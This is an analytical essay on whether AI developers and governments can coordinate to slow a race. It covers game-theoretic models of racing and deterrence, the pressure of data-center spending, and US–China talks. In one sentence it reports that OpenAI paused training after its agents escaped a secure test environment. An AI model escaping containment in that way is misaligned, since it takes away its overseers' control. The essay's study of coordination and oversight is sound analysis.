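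California's 2025 AI safety law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. An international agreement with the same threshold could have missed some of the most capable models. The threshold would also loosen over time as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years.

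Anthropic helped reduce this informational obstacle by revealing something its rivals would have liked to know. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Rivals who rely on such estimates might think they are further behind than they are, or that a competitor is breaking a limit when it isn't.

Sharing information is easier when nobody loses by it. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) describes how each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, withheld their methods and moved up their own switch to safer standards to the first half of 2027.

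The two companies compete fiercely, but neither would have gained much by publishing an attack that could also be used against itself. Their statement shows that they can coordinate quickly on a shared danger, but it is much weaker evidence that either would delay a profitable model for the other's sake.

### A model of the race

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI development with firms that respond to higher productivity by producing more, when they and their workers would be better off working less. The model has five conditions:

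- Several actors make independent decisions.
- Each can hold back or race, and racing harms the others.
- Each does better by racing, whatever the others do.
- Everyone would prefer that all hold back rather than that all race.
- Nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

If the third and fourth conditions hold and the actors choose only once, the only stable outcome is that they all race, even though they would all prefer that everyone hold back. This is because each actor does better by racing whatever the others do. Dasdan argues that both conditions are plausible for AI but doesn't claim to have established them. How well the model fits a handful of leading developers depends on each condition.

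**How many actors are there?** Dasdan counts developers, universities, open-source communities, states and companies that only use AI. Far fewer actors can build the most capable models, and a small group may find restraint easier. Suppose there are five developers, and racing brings a developer 10 but causes harm of 30, which all the developers share equally. A developer that races bears only 6 of the harm it causes, for a net gain of 4, but if all five race, each gains 10 and bears 30. With only two developers, a racer would bear 15 of the harm it causes, so neither would have a reason to race. But most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who don't work for any developer, so a developer's share might be small even if it had only one rival.

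Dasdan treats the choice between racing and restraint as a simplification. Real developers can also slow down a little, delay only certain kinds of research, or admit evaluators without slowing down at all. Leaving out these options makes the situation look more hopeless than it is, because developers who can't agree to stop might still agree to one of these smaller steps.

Anthropic's statement in June implies that racing isn't always better, at least for Anthropic. If a developer would sincerely rather hold back when its rivals do, its choice depends on whether it trusts them to hold back. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 6 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. With five developers, where a single racer spoils the deal for everyone, each would have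 to be about 90 percent sure of each of the other four.

Dasdan cites Katzke and Futerman, who describe a race to superintelligence as this kind of trust problem. But there is some evidence that developers don't always race. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

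But one actor set on racing can be enough to start a race. In an example from Dasdan's paper, actors A and B each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only B races, B gets 4 and A gets 0. If only A races, A gets 2 and B gets 0. A would rather hold back as long as B does, but B does better by racing whatever A does, so A does better by racing too.

The likely winner of a race might not prefer restraint. Dasdan replies that a disaster would harm the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that rivals may soon copy whatever the winner builds.

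These replies depend on what developers believe. Suppose five developers can each get 20 if they all hold back, or they can race for a prize of 100 that only one will get. Racing risks a disaster in which each would lose 100. If each has a 20 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 20 to each before counting the risk of disaster, so even a small risk makes restraint better. A developer that thinks it has a 30 percent chance of winning will prefer to race if it thinks the risk of disaster is below about 8 percent. If all five are this confident, they may all race, even though their estimated chances of winning add up to an impossible 150 percent.

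In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one group ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe and the other with 0.12 percent. The two groups would disagree about what such a developer should do, so developers with identical values could fail to agree on a slowdown because they disagree about the facts.

The US government could enforce an agreement among American developers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

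One actor gave an order in this episode, so it doesn't show that developers are coordinating better. But a government that can withdraw a model could also enforce a common speed limit. The United States mainly lacks the will to do so. Vice President Vance, for example, has said that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

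### If the race goes on for many rounds

Developers meet again and again, so each can threaten to race later if a rival cheats now. Dasdan works out when this threat is enough. Let G be what a developer gains by cheating once, v what it gains in each round from everyone holding back, ψ the chance that the others detect cheating, and δ how much each round counts compared with the one before. If the others respond to cheating by racing forever, holding back pays when

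G ≤ ψ × v × δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose a developer gets 10 points in each round if all developers hold back, 6 if all race, and 14 if it races alone. It gains 4 points by cheating, and loses 4 in every later round if it is caught. If each round counts 90 percent as much as the one before, all the later rounds together count as much as nine present ones, so a developer that is caught loses 36 points. About an 11 percent chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating.

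Two changes would make the agreement much harder to keep. If cheating once could bring a decisive lead worth 40, even certain detection wouldn't deter it, because a developer would lose only 36 by getting caught. And if developers expected the race to end soon, later rounds would count for less. If each round counted half as much as the one before, a developer would lose just 4 by getting caught, so cheating would be worthwhile unless detection was certain.

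Embedded evaluators would help by making detection more likely. But faster AI progress could make the prize larger and the remaining race shorter, which would weaken the threat. The formula also assumes that there are no false alarms and that the only punishment is a return to racing. A regulator that could impose fines would make agreements easier to keep.

### Three trillion dollars of reasons to hurry

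Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, an article in The Next Web. The total includes data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Because of the build-out, Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they bring in.

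These commitments give companies a selfish reason to oppose delay. Suppose a company has borrowed $200 billion at 5 percent interest to build data centers. Every six months they sit idle would cost it $5 billion in interest alone. It would also worry that a rival might win the customers it needs to repay the debt.

If development slowed, though, companies could still use the data centers to run existing models for paying customers, and the money they have already committed doesn't depend on who builds the next model first. The spending is therefore a stronger reason to resist a ban on using AI than to resist a limit on how fast new models improve. Investors may disagree if they funded the data centers because they expected rapid progress.

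Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also didn't sign the White House Accord. Even if all six signatories kept their promises, companies that had made none would control a large part of the money.

### The United States and China

In September 2026, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In a footnote, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* praises the plan for a hotline (Amodei, 2026).

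A hotline could help with the information problem. Suppose AI agents from China break into an American power company without orders from China's government. Chinese officials could use the hotline to explain this before the United States retaliated. But they would say the same thing if they had ordered the attack, so the Americans would also need evidence, such as records of the agents' instructions.

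Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

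In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more decisions, but it is much harder to hold anyone to because neither government has said what "involved" means. The word covers both a soldier who approves a thousand targets in an hour and one who studies each target for an hour.

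The war in Ukraine shows how quickly the military disadvantage of keeping a human in control can grow, which might make such a promise hard to keep. Dasdan cites one account in which about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. A drone that can steer itself doesn't need the signal, so each side has a strong reason to automate. Ukraine's stated policy is to keep humans in control of final decisions, but by late 2025 some of its drones could pursue and strike a target by themselves once they had locked on to it. Russia and Ukraine had no agreement to limit drones, so we can't tell from the war whether one would have lasted.

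Concern about rank is the other large obstacle to coordination. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. To China, this could look like an offer to slow down and stay in second place. Chinese leaders who worry about their position relative to the United States might refuse, even if the deal would make both countries safer.

Americans also disagree about how much they need China's cooperation. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects to Amodei's apparent view that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland believes that making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead would last. If the United States were seven months ahead and halved its speed while China continued at full speed, the lead would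 be gone in 14 months.

Lifland would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In Fearon's terms, the pause would be a believable signal because a government that cared only about winning would be unwilling to pause. The United States would also lose part of its lead if China didn't respond.

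Amodei says that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and supporters of a pause disagree about facts, such as how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and perhaps also about which outcome would be worse.

### A quarrel about who should decide

Most of these obstacles involve money, rank or trust, but in November 2026 AI leaders also argued in public about values. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Altman both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

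Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The leaders may disagree less than the argument suggested, since all three publicly favor human control. They also compete for customers and political support, and it is useful to be known as the company that trusts people. But even if the dispute was partly about reputation, learning more about what AI can do wouldn't settle whether people should rule themselves even if they do it badly. Someone who thinks they should will want to prevent a transfer of power to a superintelligence, while someone who thinks a superintelligence would govern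 better will want developers to prepare for one.

So far, such differences don't seem to have blocked agreement. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all signed the White House Accord less than two months before, because people with very different hopes for the future can all want safety audits. The differences would matter much more in an agreement about which decisions AI systems are eventually allowed to make.

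### Why a few years can't settle the question

The events of 2024 to 2026 hardly test either of Assadi's arguments for optimism. AI company leaders were already extremely rich in 2024, and economic growth since then hasn't come close to multiplying anyone's income a thousandfold. They also haven't had centuries to reflect on their values with superintelligent advisers. The recent record is better evidence of whether today's rivals can trust one another than of how their preferences will change.

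The record is also small. Most of the promising events happened within three months of one another, and several were responses to the same incident and the same essay. Suppose such a record has a 60 percent chance of occurring if coordination will improve in the long run, and a 50 percent chance if it will deteriorate. Someone who had thought the two outcomes equally likely should now put the chance of improvement at about 55 percent. The 60 and 50 percent figures are invented, but a much larger gap between them would be hard to justify.

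Earlier weapons treaties took decades. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and states banned their use in 1925 but didn't agree on a comprehensive treaty until 1993. Governments proposed international control of nuclear weapons within a year of their first use in 1945. By 1948 those proposals had failed and an arms race was beginning, so the prospects for an agreement would have looked poor, but states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

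AI developers and states may not have as long. Dasdan points out that governments reached these treaties after seeing what the weapons did, but an agreement on the most dangerous AI systems might have to come before anyone deploys them. So coordination could keep improving at its historical pace and still come too late.

The accord's deadlines will soon provide somewhat better evidence, but hiring an auditor by December 31 is easy. Stronger evidence will come from how a company responds when its auditor finds a serious problem with a model ready for release and a rival is about to release one just as good.
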